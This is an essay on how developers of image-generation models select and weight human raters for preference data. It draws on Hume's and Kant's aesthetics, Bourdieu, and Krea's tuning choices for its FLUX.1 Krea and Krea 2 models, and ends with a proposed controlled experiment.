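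The calculation above supports Guo and colleagues' claim about what such a filter removes. It's less clear how much the filter contributed to HPSv3's low scores for unconventional images, because only about 43% of the training pairs came from the screened raters. The rest came from older datasets and Midjourney users' choices. To find out, someone would need to train a second version on all the raters' votes, including those on the discarded pairs.

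Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an "aesthetic calibration test" that raters had to pass before judging images for the company's aesthetic predictor. The team found that people differ considerably in aesthetic sensitivity and that training doesn't reliably improve it, so they selected raters for it.

Each rater then ranked a set of images in a tournament. Every round paired images that had done about equally well so far, which reduced the number of comparisons needed. Baidu's team found that when several raters shared a tournament, the results were inconsistent because the raters' implicit standards conflicted. If those raters had already passed the calibration test, the test must have left real differences in taste between them.

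Baidu tested the predictor on 1,000 images. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, compared with 0.45 for the best rival and 0.29 for LAION's predictor. But the human raters had backgrounds in fine art, design and photography, and had all passed the same calibration test. The result shows that the predictor learned what screened raters like, but not that they judge better than other people, because their own ratings were the standard. Baidu also counts a strong preference for black-and-white photographs as a bias in two rival predictors, though in a human rater the same preference might simply be a matter of taste.

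OpenAI's screening of labellers for InstructGPT, its tuned version of GPT-3, is an older example. Ouyang and colleagues judged some test material themselves and measured how often candidates agreed with them when flagging sensitive content and when ranking answers. The cut-off was about 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a cut-off score of 6 out of 7. Finally, they said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

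The researchers wanted people who would notice harmful outputs and be sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Testing for this is reasonable, but whether a rater agrees with the researchers on which answer is better also depends on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how language model developers choose values and data, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

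### What screening improves

It is easier to show that screening keeps out people who click at random than that it improves everyone else's judgements. Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 76.5% for their dataset, against 59.9% for its predecessor, HPDv2. But they also added professional-quality photographs and images from newer generators, so some of the increase may come from easier pairs.

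Ouyang and colleagues hired a second, unscreened group of labellers from the same companies. These labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The two groups may have judged different material, so the gap doesn't show that screening reduced agreement, but there is no sign that screening increased it. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* likewise reports that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates "did not help".

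Careless raters may do less harm than we'd expect if their errors are random. If a fifth of raters click at random, a 60–40 preference for one image over another shows up as 58–42. The same image still wins, though the developer needs roughly 60% more votes to be equally sure of the result. But if a filter removes people with unusual taste, a different image may win, and collecting more votes from the remaining raters won't correct that.

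Screening is more valuable when careless raters err in the same direction. For example, raters who don't read the prompt might all choose the prettier picture, and collecting more of their votes would not cancel out the error.

### Comparing raters with themselves

A's problem is that the developer compares her with other people, so one remedy is to compare her choices with her own earlier ones. A repeat-consistency test does this without a reference panel. The rater sees some pairs again after a delay, with left and right swapped, and the developer counts how often the rater chooses the same image.

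The table compares HPSv3's pass mark with a repeat test that requires 17 matching choices out of 20. The percentages are each invented rater's calculated chance of passing.

| Rater | Agrees with panel on 16 of 20 | Repeats own choice on 17 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful with unusual taste | 24% | 98% |
| B, panel's taste with random errors | 83% | 21% |
| Clicks at random | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Always clicks on the left | 0.6% | 0% |

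Swapping the sides is essential, because otherwise the last rater would repeat every choice and get a perfect score.

A developer can also look for contradictions, which avoids the risk that raters remember their earlier answers. Someone who prefers the photograph to the gouache, and the gouache to an ink drawing, should prefer the photograph to the ink drawing. If a rater slips on a fraction e of pairs, then

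chance of changing a repeated choice = 2 × e × (1 − e)

chance that three choices contradict one another = e × (1 − e)

So contradictions are half as common as changed choices. They would appear in about 2.5% of sets of three for A, 13% for B, and 25% for someone clicking at random. Real people may also contradict themselves without being careless, for instance if they judge one pair by colour and the next by composition.

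To handle a rater like B, a developer could put each rater's accuracy about their own preferences into the weight formula, which would make A's weight 3.6 and leave B's at 1.73. But A's taste would then have about twice as much influence as B's because A clicks more carefully, which is hard to justify.

A better option is to ask B about each pair three times and record the image he picks most often. The correct answer is now the image B really prefers, so Condorcet's theorem applies to his three choices if his slips are independent. The chance of recording his real preference rises from 85% to 94%. This costs three times as much, but A and B still have one vote each.

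A rater can be consistent without being competent, though. A bored rater who always picks the brighter picture will pass every repeat test. Careful raters may fail if the images are so close that they have no preference, so the test should include pairs with clear differences or allow "no preference" as an answer. The pass mark may also need to depend on the material, because Leder's participants were less consistent about abstract paintings than about faces. If someone's taste changes between the two sessions, the test will count the change as an error.

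### Testing only what has an answer

The bored rater would fail a test with questions that have checkable answers, such as whether the sign spells the requested word or which image shows three cats. Developers who already break prompts into yes-or-no questions, as Ban and colleagues do, could reuse some of those questions in the test.

Counting cats is too easy a test for someone who will judge lighting and composition. Raters could take a harder one without having to say which picture is better. They could identify where the light is coming from, which of two images has been compressed, or which of two imitations is closer to Richard Scarry. The last task resembles the fidelity test that the expert and lay readers took. Raters who pass would show that they can see the relevant differences, whatever they think of them.

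A competence test can still select for taste indirectly. People who can identify the direction of light are more likely to be photographers, and photographers may like similar pictures.

A developer can check for this by letting everyone who took the test, including those who failed, vote on some pairs that differ only in style. If the people who failed are just careless, their votes will be closer to 50–50 but still favour the same image as the votes of those who passed. For example, a group whose real preference is 80–20 would appear to split 71–29 if its members slipped as often as B does. Random slips can't turn a majority into a minority, so if the people who failed clearly favour a different image, and each image appeared equally often on each side, the test has filtered out a taste.

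This check requires the developer to pay for votes from raters it has rejected. But it would need only a handful of pairs, and a few hundred votes on each would reveal large differences.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers can also record disagreement instead of removing it. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried this with chatbot answers to questions about Malaysian life, including language, religion and work. For each of 107 prompts, three of the 20 participants read three answers and marked each one as acceptable or not, instead of choosing the best.

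On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most popular answer for these prompts would discard at least one other answer with majority support. Chua and colleagues argue that these extra answers often reflect legitimate points of view rather than noise.

The 79% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had ticked answers at random at that rate, we'd expect two or more answers to get majority support on about 80% of prompts. The figure therefore shows that people found most answers acceptable, but not that they saw merit in the same ones.

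Participants' written reasons are more convincing. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted an answer with practical advice about corporate life. Two also accepted another answer because it explained the tension between Malay's role in national identity and the way private companies usually communicate.

Even so, the format would be useful for images, because asking "would you use this picture?" would help distinguish a glossy compromise that nearly everyone is happy with from one that people only prefer to something dull.

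Keeping disagreement also requires more than one vote per pair. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, and note that more labels would help them find disagreements. Ma and colleagues collect at least nine votes on each pair in their main dataset. A developer could train on the actual split of those votes without discarding any pairs, so that a 60–40 preference produces a gap of 0.4 points.

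HPSv3 allows for some uncertainty by predicting a range of scores for each image instead of a single number. This raised its accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on pairs from the PickScore dataset, and from 76.3% to 76.9% on pairs from its own. But the developer can't tell from a wide range or a 60–40 split whether the minority clicked carelessly or really preferred the gouache, and would still need to give some raters a repeat test.

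## Is anyone's taste better than anyone else's?

A rater who makes the same choices when asked again and can tell where the light in a picture comes from has shown that she judges carefully. This doesn't show that the pictures she prefers are better than those another careful rater prefers. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether one person's taste can be better than another's, and many still start from an essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume.

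### Hume's true judges

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) first presents the case against having any standard. On this view, an opinion about a matter of fact can be wrong because it may not match something outside the mind. A feeling doesn't refer to anything outside itself, so a thousand people can each feel differently about one poem and all be right. Hume accepts part of this argument, since he also thinks beauty exists in the mind rather than in the object.

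But Hume doubts that anyone consistently applies the principle that all tastes are equal. He says that calling John Ogilby, a minor poet, the equal of John Milton would sound as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. In his view, we treat tastes as equal only when the works are close in merit. Hönekopp's results fit this, as private taste mattered relatively more for the middling faces. Still, agreement about the extremes doesn't prove that the few who disagree are wrong.

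Hume explains how a feeling could be mistaken by comparing taste with the senses. We don't trust someone with a fever to judge flavours. We say an object's true colour is the one a healthy person sees in daylight, even if colour exists only in the mind. Similarly, he thinks human minds are built so that certain qualities tend to please us, and that a person who feels no pleasure in them may be distracted, inexperienced or unable to perceive them. His evidence is that Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome, and that readers in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years later.

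In a story from *Don Quixote*, two relatives of the squire Sancho Panza taste wine from a large barrel. Both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The key proves that both men detected something real, but not that a hint of iron makes wine worse. A third man might have noticed the iron and liked it. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, likewise points out that the story needs something to connect the taste of iron and leather with the quality of the wine. For art, Hume makes this connection through the "rules of art", generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and periods.

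He describes how a good critic could use such a rule against a bad one. The good critic shows the bad one examples in which a quality is obvious, and the bad critic agrees that he dislikes it there. The good critic then shows that the same quality is present, more faintly, in the work they are arguing about, and the bad critic has to admit that he missed it.

We could try this with image raters. Suppose someone prefers a portrait with slightly plastic-looking skin to a more natural one, but dislikes plastic-looking skin when it is obvious. If they change their mind once we point out the plastic look, their first choice was a mistake by their own standard. But if they also like the obvious cases, we can't use this argument to show that they were wrong. Hume has to assume that such people are rare, and he does claim that the principles of taste are nearly the same in everyone.

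A true judge, in his account, has five marks:

- **Delicacy:** noticing small qualities in a mixture, and feeling pleasure or displeasure at them.
- **Practice:** experience with the kind of art in question, including looking at each work more than once.
- **Comparison:** knowing works of different quality, so as not to admire a crude painting for its bright colours.
- **Freedom from prejudice:** considering a work from the point of view of its intended audience.
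- **Good sense:** understanding how the parts fit together and whether the work achieves its purpose.

Some of Hume's requirements for a critic are hard to apply in ordinary pairwise voting. Hume warns of a "florid and superficial" beauty that pleases at first but soon grows dull, and a rater who glances at each pair once can't tell whether a picture has it. To be free from prejudice, a critic who dislikes picture books would also have to judge the gouache of the cat as a page for a child.

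The standard of taste is then the joint verdict of people who have all five marks. Hume admits that such people are rare and that we may argue about who they are, but he thinks those arguments are about facts. A developer who followed him would give these judges nearly all the weight when they agree, but Hume gives no rule for combining their votes when they disagree.

### Do we need good art to find good judges?

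The most common objection is that the account is circular. Windsor quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. A developer would reason in the same circle if they chose artists because they pick good images, then called the images good because those artists picked them.

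Kivy thought the circle could be broken, because we can find out whether someone has good sense or is prejudiced without knowing which art is good. Windsor agrees about good sense and prejudice, but thinks delicacy is a bigger problem than Kivy realised. Delicacy includes taking pleasure in the right qualities, and we seem to need delicate judges to tell us which qualities those are.

Another philosopher, Jeffrey Wieand, replied that the circle affects only our ability to recognise true judges, who might still exist and determine what is beautiful. Windsor finds this unsatisfying, because a standard that nobody can locate is useless and we have no reason to believe in it.

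Windsor's own reply is that Hume has an independent starting point in the test of time. Some works go on pleasing people across centuries and countries, and we can establish this without a panel of true judges. We can then derive the rules of art from those works, use the rules to find people with delicate taste, and ask these people about other works, so that each step depends only on earlier ones.

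For example, a disciple's outstretched hand in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large for its position. A viewer who spots this and many similar faults elsewhere gives us evidence of delicacy. But the rule about proportion covers only the hand. We still need a judge to decide how good the whole painting is, and whether the rule applies at all, since a cubist might distort a hand on purpose.

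*Hume's Aesthetic Standard* (Galgut, 2012) compares Hume's true judges to judges in certain common-law traditions. According to Windsor, Galgut also holds that the rules of art consist largely of the true judges' verdicts. Windsor objects that this would make Hume's account circular again, because we need the rules to find the judges.

The reply removes the logical circle, but the test of time may be unreliable. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and critics rediscovered him only in the early twentieth, so anyone who applied the test in 1850 would have got a misleading answer. Thomas Kinkade's paintings are popular now although critics dislike them, and we may have to wait two centuries to see whether their popularity lasts. Styles peculiar to image generators are too new to have passed or failed the test. A developer could assess raters on old paintings, but would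 have to assume that their skill carries over to the new styles.

The test may not be fully independent of critics either. Windsor reports James Noxon's observation that works tend to survive because people who care deeply about art preserve them. Windsor answers that these people have no privileged role, since a masterpiece is a work that has won uniform consent. But people can consent only to works they have been able to see. If earlier critics decided what to hang in galleries, later approval partly results from those critics' choices.

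Hume says everyone would agree that these five marks make someone a good judge, but Windsor suggests some exceptions. Intoxicated listeners may appreciate certain kinds of dance music best, and the art critic Clement Greenberg avoided practising with a painting before giving his verdict. If different arts call for different qualities, a developer would need separate judges for fashion photographs and children's illustrations.

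### Why care what the judges enjoy?

Even if we could identify Hume's true judges, someone who enjoys Kinkade might still ask why the judges' pleasures should matter to him. In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson treats this as the real problem with Hume's theory.

*Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013) summarises Levinson's view that ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate masterpieces, the works that have stood the test of time. On this view, a work's artistic value is its capacity to give such critics experiences that are rewarding in themselves, so their enjoyment is a sign of what the work can offer anyone able to take it in. If you want the most rewarding experiences, you therefore have a reason to develop your taste towards theirs.

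*A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, which builds on Levinson's work, treats a standard of taste as a way to predict which works will give us the most pleasure. But which works those are can change as we learn. Suppose Nora now gets 6 units of enjoyment from a glossy picture and 3 from an austere drawing. After a year of studying drawings, she would get 5 from the picture and 9 from the drawing. An ideal critic who recommends the drawing has given her a good reason to spend the year studying, but if she just wants a picture this afternoon, following the advice would halve her enjoyment.

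Levinson's answer therefore supports giving ideal critics a lot of weight in advice to people who want to develop their taste, but it gives much less support to using the critics' verdicts to choose pictures for people who don't.

Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, doubts that we can even make the long-term prediction. Our responses to art depend on our character and life history, and becoming an ideal critic would change our character. So we are unlikely to know reliably how our ideal selves would respond to a particular work. Nora, for example, couldn't be sure of the 9 in advance. This objection seems stronger against predictions about one person than about people in general, because we could still find out whether most people who study drawings come to enjoy them more.

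Another objection is that perfecting our taste could mean losing our aesthetic individuality, which we value. Levinson himself worried that ideal critics would all have the same preferences. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas calls a world in which everyone loves the same things a nightmare. Levinson replied that ideal critics could still prefer different works of equal merit.

In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) thinks they are worrying about the wrong thing. It wouldn't bother him if someone in every city shared his taste. He is more concerned about people like Oliver, an imaginary man who loves Proust and Radiohead and doesn't much care for Mozart. An ideal critic offers Oliver access to all the beauty in the world, but Oliver fears that accepting would damage his attachment to the works he loves. In Nora's case, the glossy picture loses only one point, but that may not measure her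 loss if the picture has been important in her life.

This is a good objection to the idea that everyone should try to become an ideal critic. But Oliver could still ask one for advice about films, if he has no strong attachments there.

### Kant on demanding agreement

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant denies that we can settle a question of beauty by consulting other people, however well qualified they are. He separates the beautiful from the agreeable. The smell of a flower may be agreeable to one person and give another a headache, and neither can fault the other. But someone who calls the flower beautiful claims that everyone ought to take pleasure in it.

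Kant bases the claim on the way imagination and understanding work together when we contemplate the flower, rather than on a rule, because no rule can make us feel pleasure. All people have these two abilities, so he argues that a pleasure that comes only from their interaction should be open to everyone.

Yet nobody can prove to me that a poem is beautiful if I don't feel it. If a hundred people admire it, I may wonder whether I have read enough poetry, but they can't show that I am wrong. Kant compares this to food. Even if I hear that a dish contains all my favourite ingredients, I still have to taste it. He also describes a young poet who ignores the public's low opinion of his work and gives up his own high opinion only years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement.

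Kant seems to contradict Hume here. Hume thinks a bad critic has to give in when he hears the rule, while Kant would rather suppose that the rule is wrong or doesn't apply. But Windsor concedes that Hume overstates his case, since a rule of art gives only provisional evidence about a particular work. On that reading, Kant and Hume are closer than they first appear, though Hume still thinks the evidence can show whose taste is better.

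Kant says that the validity of a judgement of taste doesn't rest on "a collection of votes". On his view, no weighting of raters could establish which image is beautiful, whether it favoured experts or treated everyone equally, though an expert's verdict could give us a reason to look again. Votes could still show which images people find agreeable, since that is a fact about the voters.

Kant's view also counts against telling raters to judge for the typical user. He insists that a judgement of taste must come from the person's own pleasure, so a rater who guesses what others will like is predicting their reactions rather than making a judgement of taste.

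### Taste and class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied whose pleasures people treat as good taste. His book *Distinction* (1979) draws on surveys of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. When asked which pieces of music they preferred, manual workers often chose *The Blue Danube*, while university teachers were more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. People with more schooling were also more likely to say that something as ordinary as a cabbage could make a beautiful photograph.

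Bourdieu argued that families and schools teach some people how to respond to art, and that their taste then marks them as members of a higher class. In a line quoted in The American Scholar's *Matters of Taste*, he says a work of art has meaning and interest only for viewers who have this cultural competence, which he calls a "code".

If good taste is only a class marker, ranking people's tastes looks like ranking the people themselves. Chicago Review's *Ideas as Aesthetics* describes the worry that telling someone to prefer *Madame Bovary* to the television show *The Apprentice* would be an act of social domination. The essay discusses the literary critic Michael Clune, who answers this worry with Hume's theory. According to Public Books' *Do the Humanities Need Experts or Skeptics?*, Clune thinks judging art is a skill that only some people have had the chance to learn.

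The survey results are compatible with both views. Knowledge of Latin also used to follow class and schooling, but the people who learned it really could read it. The trained readers' agreement about fiction is compatible with both views too.

Bourdieu's findings cast more doubt on the test of time. If people learn to admire Homer at schools that most children never attend, the uniform consent may come from a fairly narrow group. Hume adds to this doubt by choosing "a peasant or Indian" as his example of someone who would admire a crude painting.

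A joint verdict is also less informative when the judges have similar backgrounds. Suppose there is a correct verdict, as Hume assumes, and each judge's score departs from it by an error of typical size. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n judges is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with one another are worth about 1.8 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind can't raise that number above 2. A developer who takes seriously Bourdieu's claim that schooling shapes taste should therefore look for judges with different schooling, and give more weight to verdicts on which they agree.

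### Disagreement without error

Suppose one person says the gouache of the cat is more beautiful than the photograph, and another denies it. They seem to contradict each other, but neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement.

Disagreement about taste is hard to explain. If two people with different preferences each meant only "I like this one more", they wouldn't be contradicting each other. A relativist says that they do disagree about a single claim, which is true by one person's standard of taste and false by the other's, and that no standard is the correct one.

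People can still make mistakes on this view, for instance by overlooking something that they would dislike if they noticed it. Relativism would therefore support correcting raters' slips, but it gives no reason to count one standard more because it is better. Nor does it imply that all standards should count equally, which is a moral claim rather than a claim about beauty. (Even if some people do judge better, it is a further question whether that gives them a right to decide for others.)

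Comparing Ogilby with Milton is awkward for relativists, who have to say that someone who reads both poets carefully and prefers Ogilby has made no mistake. They can explain that this sounds absurd because almost everyone's standard favours Milton. Hume would insist that the reader has missed something. But if the reader can identify every quality that Milton's admirers point to and still prefers Ogilby, it is hard to see what Hume could add, except that the reader's mind must be defective.

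Hume himself allows for some faultless disagreement. He thinks equally good judges can differ because of their temperaments or the customs of their time and country. A reader may prefer the love poet Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some people prefer comedy and others tragedy. A critic is wrong to condemn every style except one, but having a favourite is innocent, and no standard can settle such preferences.

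The choice between a photograph and a gouache is probably a matter of temperament, for true judges as well as for everyone else. So even Hume would give the judges extra weight only when they compare a good gouache with a bad one, or a good photograph with a bad one.

Hume believes that these innocent differences affect only how strongly we praise or blame a work. Participants in Leder's experiment agreed little about abstract paintings, which suggests that the differences may be larger than Hume believes, although he could attribute the disagreement to their inexperience.

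It can also be hard to tell an innocent difference from a prejudice. Hume tells critics to overlook the pagan religion in ancient poetry. But he says religious bigotry disfigures two French tragedies, *Polyeucte* and *Athalie*, though he admits that Parisian audiences applauded the sentiments he objects to. He considers the bigotry a real fault in the plays, but a French critic with all five marks might have called his objection an English or Scottish prejudice. The essay offers no independent test to decide between them, so anyone relying on a panel of true judges would still have to decide which of their disagreements were blameless.

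## What happens when a developer picks raters for a chosen look?

A developer may tune a model on their own taste because they expect users to be happier with a definite look than with whatever wins a general vote, even if they don't think their taste is better than other people's. Krea, a startup that makes image tools for designers, argued for this in 2025 when it released FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator it developed with Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux models.

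### Krea's argument against mixing tastes

Krea wanted to get rid of the "AI look", which Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* describes as waxy skin, overly smooth textures and generic compositions. In its own post about the release, Krea partly blamed LAION's aesthetic predictor, which it found to favour women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, but it put more blame on tuning models to everyone's preferences at once.

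Krea accepted that large and varied data help with goals that have a right answer, such as legible text and correct anatomy, but thought that mixing people's tastes was harmful for aesthetics. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A developer could easily please either user alone, but a model tuned on both sets of preferences wouldn't lean far enough toward either style. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises the predicted result as bland compromises with simple, symmetrical compositions and softened textures.

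This could happen in two ways. Pooled votes might favour a picture between the two styles, like the glossy compromise that won the earlier vote among four images. Or the two groups' votes might cancel out, so the reward model learns only the preferences they share.

Suppose half of the raters prefer photographs to drawings by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the other half prefer drawings by 2 points. Everyone prefers a smooth finish to a rough one by half a point. When raters compare a photograph with a drawing that has the same finish, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the photograph. The votes split evenly overall, so the gap in scores is 0. When they compare a smooth picture with a rough one in the same style, 62% of each group choose the smooth one, and the gap is 0.5.

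Suppose a generator starts with equal shares of all four kinds of picture and is trained on these scores with a KL penalty of λ = 0.2. Photographs stay at 50% of the output, so the raters' strongest preferences have no effect. Their weakest preference raises the share of smooth pictures from 50% to 92%.

If the developer keeps only the raters who love photographs, almost all of the model's images are photographs. But 92% of those photographs are still smooth, because these raters like a smooth finish as much as everyone else does. Choosing raters who share a favourite style therefore wouldn't remove the AI look. To remove it, a developer needs to choose raters who dislike the look or instruct raters to reject it.

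### How Krea trained the model

According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model*, Krea wanted the first stage of training to cover as many kinds of image as possible, and tuning to then narrow the model deliberately. The developers therefore wanted a base model that nobody had already tuned, and Black Forest Labs supplied a raw, 12-billion-parameter version of its Flux model.

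This base model needed unusual treatment because of how it handled guidance, a common technique for making pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, a generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

where w is usually greater than 1. The raw Flux model had learned to produce the guided prediction directly. Ordinary fine-tuning would have pulled it back toward the unguided one, so Krea wrote a custom training objective for the guided version, according to LoraAI's *FLUX 1 Krea*.

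Krea fine-tuned the model on images its team had hand-picked to match its aesthetic standards. It also added images from its earlier model, Krea 1, which made training more stable, according to LoraAI. Krea then ran preference optimisation on pairs, using a variant of a method called TPO and what Weights & Biases calls "internal preference data". Tuning used fewer than a million images in total. In Krea's experience, more data helped with stability and reducing bias, but careful selection mattered more than quantity.

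"Internal" could mean that raters knew which look Krea wanted, or that employees voted for whatever they liked. Someone copying the method would need to know which, because the first would require a written guideline and the second would require hiring people with similar taste.

The raters also weren't the only influence on the model's look. The raw base, the hand-picked images and the pictures from Krea 1 could each have reduced the waxy skin. Any of them could also explain Flux Krea's results in Guo's tests.

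### Earlier models with a house style

In 2023, Meta tuned its Emu model for a chosen look, using 2,000 images picked by its specialists. Dai and colleagues report that annotators found the tuned model's pictures more appealing than the untuned model's in about 83% of comparisons. So a small group can choose a look that other people like too. But this comparison was with an untuned model, and 2,000 good photographs chosen by a different group might have done just as well.

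Emu's vibrant pictures also somewhat resemble the bright, glossy style that Krea complained about two years later. A developer can select for a clear aesthetic and still end up close to the look that wins general votes.

Several older versions of Midjourney also had a house style, the "default aesthetic" mentioned earlier. A company with a recognisable style may not need to recruit raters who share its taste, because people who dislike the style can go elsewhere. If the company then pools its users' votes, the voters have already partly selected themselves. This self-selection also affects other developers who use those votes, as Ma and colleagues did when they included Midjourney users' choices in the training data for HPSv3.

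### What Krea changed in 2026

In May 2026 Krea released Krea 2, the first image model it had built from scratch. In the launch post, Krea (2026) complains, much as it did in 2025, that other models' default style is "polished, safe, and nice". FLUX.1 Krea replaced the usual look with one that Krea had chosen, but Krea 2 is supposed to offer many looks and let users choose.

Lee and colleagues therefore wanted the model to learn many styles, including unattractive ones. They argue that even an undesirable image can be useful if its caption is accurate, because the model can later avoid what the image shows. They don't show the model images more often because of high quality scores. They also keep AI-generated images out of the broad training stage, after finding that even a small proportion biased the outputs. FLUX.1 Krea had used images from Krea 1, but only in fine-tuning, so the two policies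 don't directly contradict each other.

Humans still choose what the model should aim for. The team fine-tunes it on a small, hand-picked set of images divided by visual domain, and in-house raters supply all the human comparisons. In Fast Company's *Welcome to the age of the underdog AI model*, Krea co-founder Victor Perez credits the result to his team's own taste and describes seven months of building the dataset and labelling it by hand.

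Even careful raters don't fully control what the model learns from their choices. Lee and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation often made the model less likely to produce the preferred picture. This can happen because the method rewards an increase in the preferred picture's likelihood relative to the rejected one's, even if both fall. Suppose a model produces each picture 10% of the time. If training cuts the preferred picture to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the preferred picture is now five times as likely as the other, but 14 percentage points have shifted to pictures that no rater compared. The team saw artefacts as the model drifted, and added a term to the training objective to limit the problem.

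In the last stage of training, the main reward is still a single Bradley-Terry score for aesthetics, alongside separate rewards for following the prompt, legible text and correct structure. Using a single score may do less harm here than in a model with one default look, because when a prompt asks for gouache, the score mostly compares one gouache with another. But it can still favour one style over others when the prompt leaves the style open.

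To prevent this, Krea rewards its prompt rewriter for variety. The developers tried gradually reducing this reward during training, but the outputs quickly became more alike once it was too small, so they kept the reward on throughout training.

Krea had selected its raters and wanted variety, but its rewriter still settled on one safe style when nothing rewarded variety. This counts against the idea that mixed tastes are the main cause of a uniform look. The image rewards may have learned partly from other people's preferences, so mixed tastes could still have contributed. But the result fits the idea that optimising hard for any single score narrows the output, whoever the raters are.

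### How much users can control

Users can also show Krea 2 the style they want. According to Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large*, they can supply up to ten reference images per request, adjust sliders for intensity, complexity and movement, and turn prompt rewriting off or set it to low, medium or high. According to fal (2026), a company that sells access to the model, they can also set how strongly each reference image affects the result.

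Separating style from subject is difficult. Lee and colleagues report that objects from the reference image often appeared in the generated one, so a user who supplied a gouache of a harbour and asked for a cat might find boats behind it. They developed a new method for training the style system, then tuned the system further on preferences.

These controls weaken one objection to a chosen look, because a user who dislikes the default can replace it without describing the alternative in words. But someone who types "cat in red moccasins" and leaves every setting alone still gets Krea's defaults, including a low level of prompt rewriting.

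The two versions of Krea 2 also suggest that developers can choose how strongly to impose a look. fal describes Medium as heavily tuned, with stable and consistent results. Large has lighter tuning, and its pictures are rawer and more varied in texture. Large is also more than twice Medium's size, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of tuning.

In October 2026 Krea released Krea 3, which edits existing images. In the announcement, reprinted in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026), Krea mostly advertises speed, price and consistency, but it also promises to keep paintings and ink drawings in their own medium. Krea's *flux 3*, a page about another company's model, also lists a technical report on Krea 3. Default style matters less in an editing model because the user's picture already determines much of the look.

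### Can a chosen look win a general vote?

Companies that make image models with a distinctive style report that these models also do well when people compare them with others. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* claims that people preferred FLUX.1 Krea to earlier open models and liked it about as much as FLUX1.1 [pro], the company's closed model. Lee and colleagues report that Krea 2 ranks among the top ten image models on Artificial Analysis, a site that ranks models using public votes, and second among those from independent labs. In the model's code repository, Krea claims first place among independent labs, perhaps because the ranking had changed.

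Canva, which makes design software, took a similar approach to its image model Craft in October 2026. Infobae's *Canva lanzó Craft, su primer modelo propio de generación de imágenes* (2026) reports that Canva's professional designers compared more than 25,000 pairs of images, and that Canva went with their judgement when automatic scores disagreed. Canva says Craft entered the ranking on DesignArena, a site where people compare AI-generated designs, in fourth place, but TechCrunch couldn't confirm this. DesignArena's voters may also have tastes closer to those of professional designers than the general public does.

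A high ranking shows that a chosen look needn't put most voters off, but not that choosing the raters helped. Craft learned from millions of templates made by people, whereas most image models learn mainly from photographs, and this difference could easily matter more than 25,000 comparisons. Krea 2 has its own architecture and training data, which could also explain its ranking. Voters also judge things like whether a cat has four legs or a sign is legible, so a technically better model can win in spite of its style.

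Perez told Fast Company that Krea is interested in work that is "more niche", with a much smaller market. He objects to models that developers train "not to fail", because artists may want pictures that most people would call bad. In a demonstration, Krea responded to "a cat riding a bicycle" with varied pictures, some of which looked hand-drawn. Google's Nano Banana kept returning something like a page from a colouring book, even after changes to the prompt. But Krea chose that example, and Nano Banana followed nearly all of Guo's requests for flawed images.

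### The missing experiment

None of these releases compares two copies of the same base model, one tuned on pooled ratings and the other on ratings from people chosen for their taste. A developer or university could run this experiment with existing methods.

Both groups of raters would see the same prompts and pairs of images and cast the same number of votes, say 50,000. The pairs should include the chosen style, the compromise and some rough or unusual pictures, since raters can't vote for something they never see. The researchers would train a reward model on each set of votes, then use each reward model to tune a separate copy of the base model.

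The number of raters could distort the comparison. If 20 selected people cast all 50,000 votes for one model and thousands of people cast the pooled votes for the other, the first model may look more distinctive only because individual quirks average out less among 20 people than among thousands. So the experiment needs a third copy of the model, tuned on the votes of 20 people chosen at random.

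Differences in tuning strength could also skew the comparison. People with similar tastes agree more often, so a reward model trained on their votes learns larger gaps between scores. With the same penalty λ, larger gaps move the generator further from its starting point. The model tuned on the selected raters' votes might then win or lose because it was tuned harder. To avoid this, the researchers could adjust λ until every copy has the same KL divergence from the starting model.

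Three groups of new people would judge the results: people who share the selected raters' taste, people from the same population as the pooled raters, and people from neither group, such as users in another country. The researchers would need about 780 independent judgements from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 55–45 preference at the usual 5% significance level. The actual number would be higher, because several judgements by one person or on one prompt aren't independent.

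The table gives possible results and their most likely explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups prefer the selected model | The chosen look is widely liked, or the selected raters judged more carefully |
| Only people with the selected taste prefer it | Selection helps that group at other people's expense |
| Nobody prefers it to the pooled model | Pooling serves even the selected group well enough |
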